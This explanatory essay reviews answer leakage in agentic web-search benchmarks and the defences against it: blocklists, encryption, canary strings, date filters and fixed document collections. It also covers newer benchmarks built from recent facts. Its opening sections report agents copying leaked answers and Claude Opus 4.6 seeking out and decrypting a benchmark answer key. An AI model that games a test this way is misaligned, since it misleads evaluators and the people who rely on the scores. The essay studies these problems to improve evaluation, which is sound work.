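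Each BrowseComp question is worth 0.079 points. Opus 4.6 with several agents lost three of its 11 flagged questions, which accounts for the drop of 0.24. (The drop for Sonnet 4.6 with several agents corresponds to seven lost questions, one more than the changelog implies.)

If Anthropic had marked all 11 flagged Opus answers wrong instead of rerunning the questions, the score would have fallen by 0.87 points, more than three times as much. Marking an answer wrong assumes b is zero, meaning the agent could never have solved the question honestly. That was false for 8 of the 11 Opus answers. The two single-agent corrections are therefore probably too large for the cases they cover.

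The detector may have missed some cases. The single-agent counts consist of cases that an earlier detector had missed, and Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent set-up for each model. In February, a better detector had also found three more cases for Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, and the score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%. In two runs, Opus 4.6 sought out the answer key, an incident recorded in OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026).

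For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic applies a blocklist to both the search tool and the page-fetching tool. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then reads every transcript and flags those in which the agent seems to have taken an answer from a page about the benchmark. Staff check the flagged transcripts by hand and mark confirmed cases wrong. Anthropic publishes the blocklist in an appendix, so outsiders can at least see which sites were blocked.

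Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, again prints a blocklist used for Humanity's Last Exam. Its agentic search section covers that benchmark and another, DRACO, but not BrowseComp.

### Whether the effect is large enough to matter

One can reasonably argue that copied answers are not a major concern. Three of the five open agents in the *Glasseek* audit lost 0.6 points or less, and none of Anthropic's BrowseComp corrections exceeded 0.71 points. These changes are smaller than the standard error of a score near 85% on 1,266 questions, which is about one point. Giving an agent more tokens or several helpers can change its score by far more.

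Wang and colleagues disagree, writing that contamination can "even alter model rankings". Their experiments don't show this, and they did not aim to compare agents, but it is plausible when scores are close. Only about fourteen answers separate four of the leading systems on BrowseComp, and the detector flagged nine extra answers for Sonnet 4.6 with one agent. Averaging several runs reduces ordinary noise, which is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, but does not remove the effect of leakage. Leaked answers nearly always raise the score, by an amount that depends on the agent and its search tool.

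Still, close rankings are a weak reason to care about leakage. If chance alone could reverse the order of two systems, a buyer should ignore that order whether or not anyone copied. A better reason is that Agents-A1 lost 5.1 points, which would be a meaningful lead in most comparisons. Its published score of 63.4% was no guide to this loss, since Apodex-mini had nearly the same score and lost almost nothing. The claim that leakage is small therefore applies only to the particular agents that someone has checked.

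Outsiders usually can't check whether a model copied its answers. Wang and colleagues point out that commercial systems return a summary and a list of references but not a full record of the search, and ask developers to release the queries, web addresses and evidence collected. The problem also affects comparisons between companies. Anthropic explains that its figures for other developers' models mostly come from those developers' own publications or from public leaderboards. A table can therefore list a score that has been corrected for copying beside one that nobody has examined, without indicating which is which.

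Cost is a weak reason to skip the check. In the medical experiments, running Tongyi Deep Research cost $384, and the judge model cost $221, about three cents for each of the 6,803 questions. BrowseComp transcripts are much longer and would cost more to check. A developer could publish the leak rate and the result of rerunning the leaked questions, the two most important inputs to the formula, without releasing transcripts. Readers would then have to trust the developer's detector, and Anthropic's first detector missed cases on both benchmarks.

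## Controlling what the model can search

Writing a new benchmark is expensive, so many developers keep the existing questions and change the conditions of the test. They can hide the answer key, block the pages that contain it, or replace the web with a fixed collection of documents. None of these measures removes answers that a model memorized during training. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own filters, which they designed only for answers found outside the model.

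### Hiding the answer key

Restricting downloads keeps web crawlers and agents away from the original file, but not from re-uploaded copies. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA both restricted downloads, yet Han and colleagues found open copies of each. They asked for several of these copies to be taken down or restricted, but someone would have to repeat the request for every new copy.

A stricter policy is to keep the test private. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) classify leaks into five types by the remedy each one defeats. They conclude that a private test set stops only one type, the leak of the questions themselves. Models could still learn the answers from the articles the questions are based on.

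Encryption scrambles the questions and answers in the published file, and the harness unscrambles them with a key. Search engines then index only meaningless characters, so an agent is unlikely to find the answers by accident. But outsiders need the key to run a public benchmark, so an agent that can run code may be able to find the key and decode the file. Han and colleagues warned in 2025 that more capable agents might get past simple encryption, and Claude Opus 4.6 has since done so in the incident recorded by the OECD. Encryption also stops protecting the answers once anyone posts a decoded copy.

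A canary string is a distinctive piece of text that a benchmark's creators put in its files. Developers can search their training data for the string and drop every document that contains it. This works only if developers run the search and every copy keeps the string. Han and colleagues found many copies without it, including some copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA from which the uploader had removed it. A research paper that prints one example question is also unlikely to include the string. Canary strings are meant to prevent pretraining contamination, and they don't prevent search-time contamination unless the harness rejects pages that contain them.

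### Blocking pages and queries

All of the agent's web requests go through the harness, so the harness can check the agent's queries, the search results and the pages the agent tries to open. Pang and colleagues apply their rules at all three points. If an agent searches for "HotpotQA Mother Love Bone answer", the harness blocks the query because it contains the benchmark's name. If the agent pastes in the question instead, the query goes through, but the harness removes any Hugging Face datasets from the results. A copy on an unlisted study site would pass every check, because nothing in its address identifies it as a copy. Many of the leaks that Wang and colleagues found were on such sites.

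*Search2Skill* (2026) adds a check on the text of each page the agent opens. The harness discards any page that contains the original question. This catches word-for-word copies on sites missing from the blocklist, but it misses translated and reworded copies, as well as pages that give the answer without the question.

Because any blocklist may have gaps, some researchers also inspect the transcripts. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can build their own solution to a large workload, used an extensive blocklist and a judge model that audited all 60 runs. Han and colleagues likewise recommend several layers of filtering, on the "Swiss cheese" principle that one layer usually catches what another misses.

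Angulo and colleagues add that a benchmark's creators cannot certify it as free of this kind of leak. Whether an agent finds an answer depends on the model, the harness and what is online that day, so the evaluator has to check each run. They also don't consider it a safeguard to tell the agent in the prompt not to look for answers, because this works only if the agent obeys.

### Limiting search by date

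Han and colleagues' date cut-off limited search to pages dated before a benchmark's release. The idea was that no copy of the benchmark could exist before then, so the cut-off should exclude every copy without anyone having to list the sites that host them.

The best evidence on whether such filters work comes from research on forecasting. To avoid waiting years for results, researchers often ask models to "predict" events that have already happened, and use a date filter to hide the outcome. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this method on 393 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. For each question, they collected about 100 pages that the search engine dated before the question opened. A judge model then scored how much each page revealed about the outcome.

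| At least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| gave strong evidence of the outcome | 71% of questions | 81% of questions |
| stated the outcome directly | 41% of questions | 55% of questions |

Some pages had changed since their listed date. A database of missile launches first published in 2017, for example, included launches up to 2023. Other pages showed old articles beside newer links, such as a 2016 article next to a snippet about a missile launch in December 2023. Some dates were wrong. A page listed as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Omissions could also be informative, as when a timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 listed no war.

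The team also measured the effect on forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. On 93 questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.244 without any pages and barely improved to 0.242 with leak-free pages, but it scored 0.108 with pages that leaked strong evidence.

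These figures probably exaggerate the problem for an ordinary agent. The team chose the 93 questions because each had at least one page that stated the outcome, and the 0.108 comes from giving the model only such pages. On average, 2.6 of the roughly 100 pages per question stated the outcome. An agent that opened five pages at random would have about a 12% chance of seeing the outcome, though a search engine that ranks relevant pages first would raise that chance.

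Leaks should also be rarer when the filter only has to exclude copies of a benchmark. A sidebar of current news can reveal the answer to a forecasting question, but not to the question about Mother Love Bone. The filter can still fail in the same way, however, because someone can add a copy of HotpotQA to a web page that dates from 2017.

A date filter also leaves the search engine's ranking unchanged. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. They suggest, among other remedies, saving collections of good web pages from different periods and searching those instead.

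### How BrowseComp-Plus was built

Chen, Ma and colleagues took this approach in *BrowseComp-Plus*, which replaces the web with 100,195 saved documents. They had to make sure the collection contained enough evidence to answer each question and enough misleading material to make that evidence hard to find.

BrowseComp supplies only questions and answers. The team gave both to OpenAI's o3 and asked it to find web pages that supported each clue. One question, for example, asks for the title of a publication about bread that has three authors, one of them an assistant professor in West Bengal. Confirming each author's details takes a separate page. The model failed to supply evidence for 124 of the 1,266 questions, and the team dropped another 137 because they couldn't download every supporting page.

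Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions. They marked the passage that supported each clue and decided whether the documents together were enough to answer the question. If not, they searched for better documents, giving up only after at least 20 minutes. 830 questions passed, with an average of 6.1 supporting documents each.

To collect misleading documents, the team used GPT-4o to split each question into about seven simpler queries, then ran these through Google and saved the results. This gave an average of 76 "hard negatives" per question. For example, a page about bread-making by other authors matches part of the question but does not answer it.

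An agent that can search only a fixed collection of saved pages cannot find an answer key posted online after those pages were saved. The benchmark's builders still have to check the collection for answer keys, but they can do this once instead of checking the web before every run.

### Separating the agent from the search engine

Fixing the documents lets researchers change either the agent or the retriever (the program that ranks documents for a query) while keeping the other the same. Chen and colleagues' basic retriever was BM25, a long-established formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Their best was Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that turns texts into lists of numbers and looks for documents whose numbers are similar to the query's, so it can match a question to a document that expresses the same idea in different words.

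| Agent | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gain in points | Searches per question with BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (32B) | 3.86% | 10.36% | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 | 10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 20.6 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 | 25.9 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 | 23.2 |

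On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 scored 52 points higher than Search-R1 when both used the BM25 retriever, so the retriever can't explain the gap. Search-R1 made fewer than two searches per question, which probably explains some of it. Memory could explain a lot too, as GPT-5 answered 26% of the questions correctly without searching and Search-R1 answered less than 1%. BrowseComp-Plus can measure the agent's effect separately from the retriever's, but its scores still combine what an agent finds by searching with what it remembers.

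The better retriever raised GPT-5's score by 14 points while slightly reducing the number of searches. It also changed the agents' ranking, since Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 with BM25 but lost to both with the neural retriever. A ranking therefore holds only for the search engine used in the test. Tests on the open web have the same problem but usually cannot reveal it.

Chen and colleagues tested how much of the difficulty lies in finding documents by giving GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents for each question. It answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 35.4% when it had to search for the documents with the better retriever. Finding the evidence was therefore the main obstacle for GPT-4.1 on these questions.

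### A badly configured baseline

The BrowseComp-Plus comparison of retrievers proved less reliable. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) reran the test with different BM25 settings and a new harness. GPT-5 with BM25 scored 74.6%, compared with 58.3% in the original BM25 runs and 73.0% in the original runs with the neural retriever. The same judge graded all three. Lin also worked on BrowseComp-Plus.

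The settings matter because the documents average more than 5,000 words. For each query word, BM25 adds a score proportional to

f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L/A)),

where f is the number of times the word appears in the document, L is the document's length and A is the average length. The setting k₁ controls how much repetition counts, and b controls the penalty for long documents. With the default k₁ of 0.9, a word that appears ten times in a document of average length counts only 1.7 times as much as a word that appears once. With Hsu and colleagues' k₁ of 25, it counts 7.4 times as much. They also raised b from 0.4 to 1, the full penalty for length. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) likewise traces BM25's poor results on these documents to the way it adjusts for length.

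GPT-5's gain of 16 points came from changes to the harness as well as to BM25's settings. The original harness returned five documents per search and showed only the first 512 tokens of each. The new one retrieves up to 1,000 documents and lets the agent page through the list and choose what to read. Harness design can matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 scored 45.1% in another team's system with the neural retriever, and 70.5% in Hsu and colleagues' system with BM25. Scores on the same fixed collection are therefore comparable only if the tools and limits also match.

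A retriever that is better on one collection may not be better on another. *SAGE* (2026) found that BM25 consistently beat neural retrievers on its own documents. One of several explanations it suggests is that its agents wrote keyword queries, which suit BM25, while agents in BrowseComp-Plus wrote more natural sentences.

### WebDetective: questions without directions

A fixed collection controls which documents an agent can find, but the question itself may still reveal what to look for. In *Demystifying Deep Search*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that HotpotQA questions include the steps for reaching the answer. The Mother Love Bone question, for example, includes the steps of finding the member who died and then looking up his former band. They also argue that BrowseComp questions list so many features of the answer that the task becomes filtering candidates.

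Their benchmark, WebDetective, has 200 questions that give neither kind of hint. One asks for the name of the Australian footballer Kane Cornes's father. That would normally take a single search, so the team also altered the copy of Wikipedia that agents search. They removed the direct link between Kane and his father, Graham, and found another route through the remaining links: Kane's brother is Chad, Chad's stepmother is Nicole, and Nicole's husband is Graham. They then hid each of these names everywhere except on the page before it in the chain, so an agent can find Graham's name only by opening Nicole's page.

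The team used Qwen3-235B to check that each step was necessary. They kept a question only if the model failed without evidence, succeeded with the whole chain, and failed when any one link was missing. People then reviewed the questions that passed.

Song and colleagues are right that following given steps is easier than working out which steps to take. But their alternative is rather artificial, since real encyclopedias don't identify a footballer's father only through his brother's stepmother. The chain also supports the answer without proving it, because Chad could be a half-brother or Nicole could have remarried. An agent could reasonably decline to name Graham on this evidence.

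WebDetective also scores finding evidence separately from using it. The first score measures whether an agent has enough knowledge to answer a question. An agent qualifies if it visited every page in the chain, or if it can fill the gaps from memory when asked directly (such as "Kane Cornes has brother ___"). It also qualifies if a judge model can answer from the pages it visited, which allows for other routes. The second score measures how well the agent turns sufficient knowledge into correct answers, and the third measures whether it declines to answer when its knowledge is insufficient. The second and third are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

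| Model | Had enough knowledge | Use of knowledge (F1) | Appropriate refusal (F1) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 71.0% | 49.4 | 9.4 | 56.0% |
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 49.6 | 8.9 | 50.5% |
| Grok-4 | 74.0% | 56.2 | 37.6 | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 72.5% | 24.2 | 6.6 | 21.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 16.0% | 10.7 | 23.6 | 24.0% |

Qwen3-235B and o3-Pro had enough knowledge to answer a similar number of questions, but o3-Pro gave more than twice as many correct answers. Qwen3's weakness was in using the knowledge it had, though its accuracy alone would suggest that it is bad at searching. GPT-5 and Grok-4 got the same number of questions right, but Grok-4 was much better at declining to answer when it lacked the evidence.

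The row for gpt-oss-120B shows a limit of the method. The model answered 24% of the questions correctly but supposedly knew enough to answer only 16%. It must have guessed some answers, or known things that the researchers' questions didn't reveal.

Song and colleagues conclude that using evidence is a major bottleneck, which seems to contradict GPT-4.1's 93.5% on BrowseComp-Plus. But in that test, GPT-4.1 received only the relevant documents and a question that listed the facts to establish. In WebDetective, the evidence is scattered through a long search history, and the agent has to work out how the facts fit together. In about a third of the cases where GPT-5 had enough knowledge, it could answer from clean evidence but not from its own cluttered search history. The results are compatible if models read well but lose track of what they have read.

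### What a fixed collection leaves out

Models that remember more still have an advantage on both benchmarks. WebDetective excludes questions that Qwen3-235B could answer from memory, but a model that knows more about Australian football may still remember who Kane Cornes's father is. WebDetective's scoring gives credit for such answers if the agent also searches. BrowseComp-Plus is public, so future models can train on its documents as well as its questions.

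A saved collection is also much tidier than the web, since its pages never change or go offline. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs doesn't fully capture interactive pages, multimedia or PDFs that are hard to convert to text, and they removed 42 questions that needed distances from Google Maps. They also excluded questions for which o3 could not find evidence even when given the answer. Those were probably among the hardest in BrowseComp, so a product that does well on the remaining two thirds may do worse on the excluded ones.

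The size of the collection also matters. To test whether 100,000 documents were enough, the team added more than nine million web pages and reran two of the weaker agents. They report that the larger collection did not change their conclusions, and the neural retriever still beat BM25. But its lead with the agent Qwen3-32B shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7, which suggests that a small collection can exaggerate the benefit of a better retriever.

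On the saved documents, GPT-5 scored 55.9% with BM25 and 70.1% with the neural retriever. With Google's search service, it scored 59.9%. A developer choosing between two retrievers for a company archive can learn a lot from tests on the saved documents, but a customer can't tell from either of those scores how often GPT-5 will succeed on the live web.

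## Questions written from new facts

Benchmarks can address memorized answers more directly by asking about events that happened after the model finished training. Fixing the set of documents an agent can search does not remove the answers the model has already memorized.

A question is fresh if answering it requires a fact from after the model's training cut-off. A recent detail doesn't make a question fresh if the model can ignore it. Suppose a Seattle museum bought one of Andrew Wood's stage costumes last week. A question about the price would be fresh, but a question about the earlier band of "the Mother Love Bone singer whose costume a museum has just bought" would not, because a model can skip the purchase and answer "Malfunkshun" from memory.

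Freshness also depends on the model. A question about an event in March is fresh for a model with a January cut-off but may be stale for one with a June cut-off.

### Old questions with changing answers

FreshQA keeps the same 600 questions and revises the answers. SealQA does much the same with about 500 questions that tend to bring up conflicting or misleading search results. Neither guarantees that the answers are new to the model, because an answer that can change may not have changed since the model was trained. If an answer changes about once every four years and the training data ended a year ago, the answer from training is still right roughly three quarters of the time.

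Zhang and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with internet access switched off. It correctly answered nearly half of FreshQA's fastest-changing questions and 31.2% of the fast-changing questions in SealQA's "Hard" subset.

RealTimeQA (2023) was an early attempt to replace old questions with new ones. It took the new questions from quizzes on news websites, which supplied only about ten per release. One lucky guess could therefore raise the score by about ten percentage points. The newer benchmarks below try to produce more questions.

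### LiveSearchBench: changes to a public database

Wikidata is a free database that volunteers edit. It stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (ICLR 2026, country, Brazil), where ICLR is a machine-learning conference. *LIVESEARCHBENCH* compares two copies of Wikidata saved a few months apart. It collects additions, which are triples found only in the later copy, and updates, where the subject and relation stayed the same but the object changed.

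A program then discards uninformative relations, ambiguous names and contradictory entries, and turns the remaining triples into questions at three levels:

- **One step.** The triple above becomes "In which country will the ICLR2026 conference be held?"
- **Several conditions.** The program starts from an answer and adds conditions until only one entry in the database fits, as in "Which football player has played for Real Madrid, Juventus, and Al Nassr?"
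- **Vaguer conditions and an extra step.** "Al Nassr" becomes "a Saudi Arabian club", and the program adds another condition to narrow the answer down again.

To check that an answer is unique, the program sends the conditions to Wikidata as a database query and keeps the question only if the query returns one result. The check is exact and takes little computation, but it proves only that Wikidata lists one answer. If a volunteer has left a club out of another player's record, the question may have two correct answers.

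A more serious weakness is that the comparison identifies when a fact was added to Wikidata, which may be long after it became true. If a volunteer adds the record label of *Return to Olympus* in June 2025, the program counts the triple as new, even though the album is from the 1990s. The filters don't require the event to be recent. Questions about such older facts may still be hard, because facts missing from Wikidata until 2025 are often obscure.

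The team built one batch of 300 questions from changes between September and December 2021 and another from changes between May and August 2025. Five PhD researchers reviewed both. The models were small and all from 2024, so they had probably seen many of the 2021 facts in training. Average accuracy across all the methods tested fell from 28.8% on the 2021 batch to 12.2% on the 2025 batch for the two smallest models, and from 35.1% to 16.9% for two larger models.

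The table compares direct answers with those of models trained to search by the Search-R1 method. Figures are exact-match percentages, averaged over the three levels.

| Model | Method | 2021 batch | 2025 batch | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | no search | 17.0 | 3.3 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | Search-R1 | 44.9 | 18.8 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | no search | 11.7 | 2.8 | 8.9 |
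| Qwen2.5 (3B) | Search-R1 | 38.0 | 21.0 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | no search | 16.0 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | Search-R1 | 51.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | no search | 20.9 | 7.0 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | Search-R1 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

The drop without search is a rough measure of how much the models remembered about the 2021 facts. The drop with search is about twice as large or more for every model, so lost memory probably explains only about half of it. (A single direct answer understates what a model knows, so the true share could be higher.)

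Some of the rest may be due to the lack of web pages about new entries. On the 2025 batch, the two larger models did worse on one-step questions (18.8%) than on questions with several conditions (21.0%). The team suggests that one-step questions often concern rare subjects that few pages cover, while extra conditions give the search engine more information to use. They also acknowledge that one batch may be harder than the other.

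### LiveNewsBench: groups of news articles

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem of old facts with new dates by starting from news events. They take event summaries from Wikipedia's day-by-day archive of major events, and GPT-4.1 turns each summary into a search query. A search service then returns articles from about 100 reputable news outlets, dated between 3 days before the event and 11 days after it. GPT-4.1 discards irrelevant articles, which leaves an average of 5.3 per event.

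GPT-5.1 reads each group of articles and writes a question that requires more than one of them, along with its answer. The guidelines exclude questions that a reader could answer with knowledge from before January 2025 and questions whose answers may later change. GPT-5.1 then answers the question again from the same articles, and the program drops the question if the two answers differ. Finally, GPT-5.1 checks the question against a reworded version of the guidelines. Since the same model writes the question and performs both checks, the checks will miss any misreading that it makes consistently.

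Human review suggests that this happens fairly often, or at least that the model often breaks the guidelines without detecting it. One of the researchers reviewed questions that had passed every automatic check, stopping after accepting 200, and rejected about 15%. An outside researcher reviewed 100 questions and rejected 19%, and the two reviewers agreed on 92% of those 100.

The main test set is the 200 accepted questions, which are about events from November and December 2025. The models could make up to five searches and visit up to five pages.

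| Model | Without search | With search | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 (thinking) | 10.0% | 84.5% | 74.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% | 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 49.5% | 46.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0% | 48.0% | 34.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 10.0% | 27.0% | 17.0 |

These differences are much larger than those on HotpotQA, so the scores depend heavily on search. But the models that guessed best could still answer a fifth of the questions without search. Major news events tend to involve well-known organisations and countries, which makes answers such as "the CIA" easy to guess even when the event is new.

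The scores also depend on more than search skill. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote its search commands in the wrong format on 44% of questions, compared with 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro scored 70.0% with a limit of three searches, 60.5% with five and 74.5% with seven. Chance is unlikely to cause swings that large on 200 questions, and better searching can't explain a lower score with a higher limit, so the cause is presumably something in how the model and harness interact.

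GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 each answered 62.5% of LiveNewsBench's questions correctly with a single search, although Zhang and colleagues describe the questions as multi-hop. Four more searches added 11.5 points for GPT-5.2 and 10 for GPT-4.1. For these models, the benchmark mostly measures whether they can find and read a recent article. That is useful to know, but the task is much easier than BrowseComp's.

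### LiveBrowseComp: obscure events from the previous 90 days

*LiveBrowseComp* is meant to be as hard as BrowseComp. Its 335 questions start from six databases covering news, films, video games, software flaws, sports and earthquakes. Programs keep only events from the 90 days before construction and remove facts that might still change, such as box-office totals.

The programs also try to remove famous events, because a model might guess them or learn about them through later training. For news, a language model rates each article on the size of its audience, the fame of the people or organisations in it and its effect on society. The programs keep only articles with mid-range scores, which reduced 459,000 articles to about 1,000. Films score higher if they have few votes, low popularity and no box-office revenue.

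In three of the six sources, however, the scoring partly favors prominent events. Earthquakes get the most points for a magnitude of 7 or more, software flaws for being critical, and sports events for signs of importance such as attendance above 50,000. This may help find events with enough written about them, but it is poorly suited to finding obscure ones.

Paid annotators then research an event and write a question with several clues, at least one of them from the 90-day window. The answer must not appear in the first three pages of results for the question's text. Other workers check each question in three ways:

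1. They follow the writer's evidence and confirm the answer. Four models also attempt the question eight times each with search, and the workers check whether any of the other answers the models propose would fit.
2. Three people try to solve the question by web search. If any of them succeeds within 30 minutes, the team drops it.
3. For each recent page in the evidence, workers look for an older page that could replace it. If they find replacements for all of them, the team drops the question.

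Three people carry out each check independently, and a fourth reviews their work. To compare LiveBrowseComp's difficulty with BrowseComp's, the team asked a separate group to attempt questions from both benchmarks for at least two hours before giving up. They solved 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions and 30% of the BrowseComp ones.

All the models scored below 2% with their search tools off. With tools, the eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp.

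| Model | BrowseComp | Rank | LiveBrowseComp | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 1 | 41.5% | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 2 | 43.2% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 3 | 41.4% | 3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 4 | 33.9% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 5 | 40.0% | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 6 | 31.7% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 7 | 38.3% | 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 8 | 30.5% | 9 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 9 | 28.0% | 11 |
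| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 10 | 28.5% | 10 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 11 | 37.6% | 6 |

### EvoBrowseComp: hard questions without human writers

LiveBrowseComp needs a lot of human labour. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to produce questions of similar difficulty automatically in *EvoBrowseComp*. They used three agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3.2, to write 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese.

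One agent starts from a person, organisation or event recently in the news, searches the web and collects short factual statements. It labels a statement as fresh if the information dates from 1 January 2026 or later. A filtering agent tries to confirm the fresh statements on other sites and removes older statements that are too well known. The first agent then combines the remaining statements into a question, replacing names and dates with vague descriptions. It must base the final answer on a fresh statement.

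The last agent redraws the question as a graph in which each link is a logical operation. For example, one link might go from a prize to its winners, and another might keep only the winners who meet a second condition. A program checks the graph for clues that connect to nothing and for shortcuts that lead straight to the answer. The agent then tells the question writer what to change, and the cycle repeats at least five times.

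Human reviewers checked 400 of the finished questions against the collected evidence, and 87.8% passed every check. If the rest of the set is similar, nearly 100 of the 800 questions have a flaw. People given two hours per question and no AI help solved 22%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 46.2% in English and 38.3% in Chinese. Without tools, it scored 9.0% and 14.0%, which is surprisingly high given that the answers should all date from 2026. Its training data may extend into that year, or it may be good at guessing.

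DeepSeek-V3.2 dates from 2025 and cannot have learned the answers in training, but it scored 6.3% in English and 10.3% in Chinese without tools. The much newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 0.8% and 3.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the questions, so it may tend to guess the kinds of answers it chooses when it writes them. A benchmark written by one model could give that model a small advantage even when the facts are new to it.

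### Whether the new fact is necessary

A benchmark's date rule doesn't guarantee that every question is fresh, and some published samples are not. For example, the answer to the LiveSearchBench question about Real Madrid, Juventus and Al Nassr is Cristiano Ronaldo, who joined Al Nassr around the start of 2023, more than two years before the 2025 batch. The vaguer version also mentions Manchester United, and Al Nassr is a useful clue there because Ángel Di María played for the other three clubs too. But anyone who follows football can answer from memory, and so can nearly any language model. The paper uses the question to explain the format, so the benchmark's own items may be better.

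One sample question in LiveBrowseComp describes a software flaw, disclosed in 2026, that runs an attacker's code when someone clicks a malicious link. It then describes an older flaw of the same type in an email marketing tool, with a severity score 0.7 points higher, and asks for the older flaw's year, which is 2020. An agent needs the 2026 flaw's score to calculate the older one's, but it might identify the tool without either score because the question also mentions two PHP files with very similar names. A model could also guess the year, with perhaps a one in ten chance of being right.

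Another sample asks for a software product made by a Canadian company whose name includes a word for a nest-building bird. The product's name comes from a measure of labour that was the subject of a World Health Organization report. The answer is WorkTime, made by NesterSoft, and both the product and the company existed long before 2026. An agent can ignore the only recent clue, which is that the product has a vulnerability.

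The team's date check doesn't detect this problem. It tests whether an older page could replace each recent page in the writer's evidence, but not whether an agent could reach the answer without that step. A better check would be to delete the recent clue and test whether people or models could still answer the question.

A third sample asks for the title of an eight-minute film by a single director and actor, released in March 2026 and made by two small production companies. The answer itself is new, so a model trained before then cannot have stored it.

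The closed-book scores below 2% suggest that models seldom exploit such weaknesses from memory alone. They don't measure whether an agent with search skips the recent clue and looks up only the old ones, using no new information.

### Explaining the lower scores

*LiveBrowseComp* reports that scores drop by roughly 25 to 40 points from BrowseComp, but its own table shows drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points, with an average of about 29. Because people found the two sets equally hard, the paper concludes that scores fell because models could no longer rely on remembered knowledge, not because the questions were harder.

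Memory is probably a large part of the explanation, but remembered answers alone don't account for the whole drop. Kimi K2.6 answered 25.5% of BrowseComp questions without tools when it had four attempts at each, and its score with tools fell by 30.7 points. Losing all of those remembered answers would still leave at least 5.2 points unexplained. Partial knowledge could explain the rest, because a model that can't name the answer may still recognise a relevant person or place during its search.

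The human comparison supports this reading, but questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for agents. A person can browse a film database or use a site's own search box, while the agents relied on one commercial search service that may have indexed few pages about an eight-minute film released weeks earlier. People also failed on about 70% of the questions in each set, and solve rates don't show whether those questions were slightly too hard or nearly impossible.

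Many runs on BrowseComp ended after very few search steps, but few did on LiveBrowseComp. This is some further evidence that agents were confirming memorized answers on BrowseComp, although some of its questions may simply be easy to search for.

Comparisons with EvoBrowseComp are weaker. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 51.4% on BrowseComp and 23.0% on the English half of EvoBrowseComp, but Wang, Wang and colleagues took the first figure from a developer's report and measured the second themselves, with a limit of 40 tool calls. The limit greatly affected some models' scores. DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded it on 75.5% of English questions at maximum reasoning effort and scored 16.5%. At a lower effort setting, it exceeded the limit half as often and scored 34.5%. The team also discarded every question that all six of its screening models answered correctly, which lowers the scores by design.

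A low score on new questions therefore doesn't directly measure how much of an old score came from memory. A fairer estimate would use the same harness, search service and limits for both sets of questions, and match them by how many web pages support each answer.

### Whether old rankings still hold

The abstract of *LiveBrowseComp* also makes a claim about rankings, that earlier ones "no longer reliably predict performance". The main evidence is Spearman's rank correlation,

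ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. The team reports 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH, and 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp.

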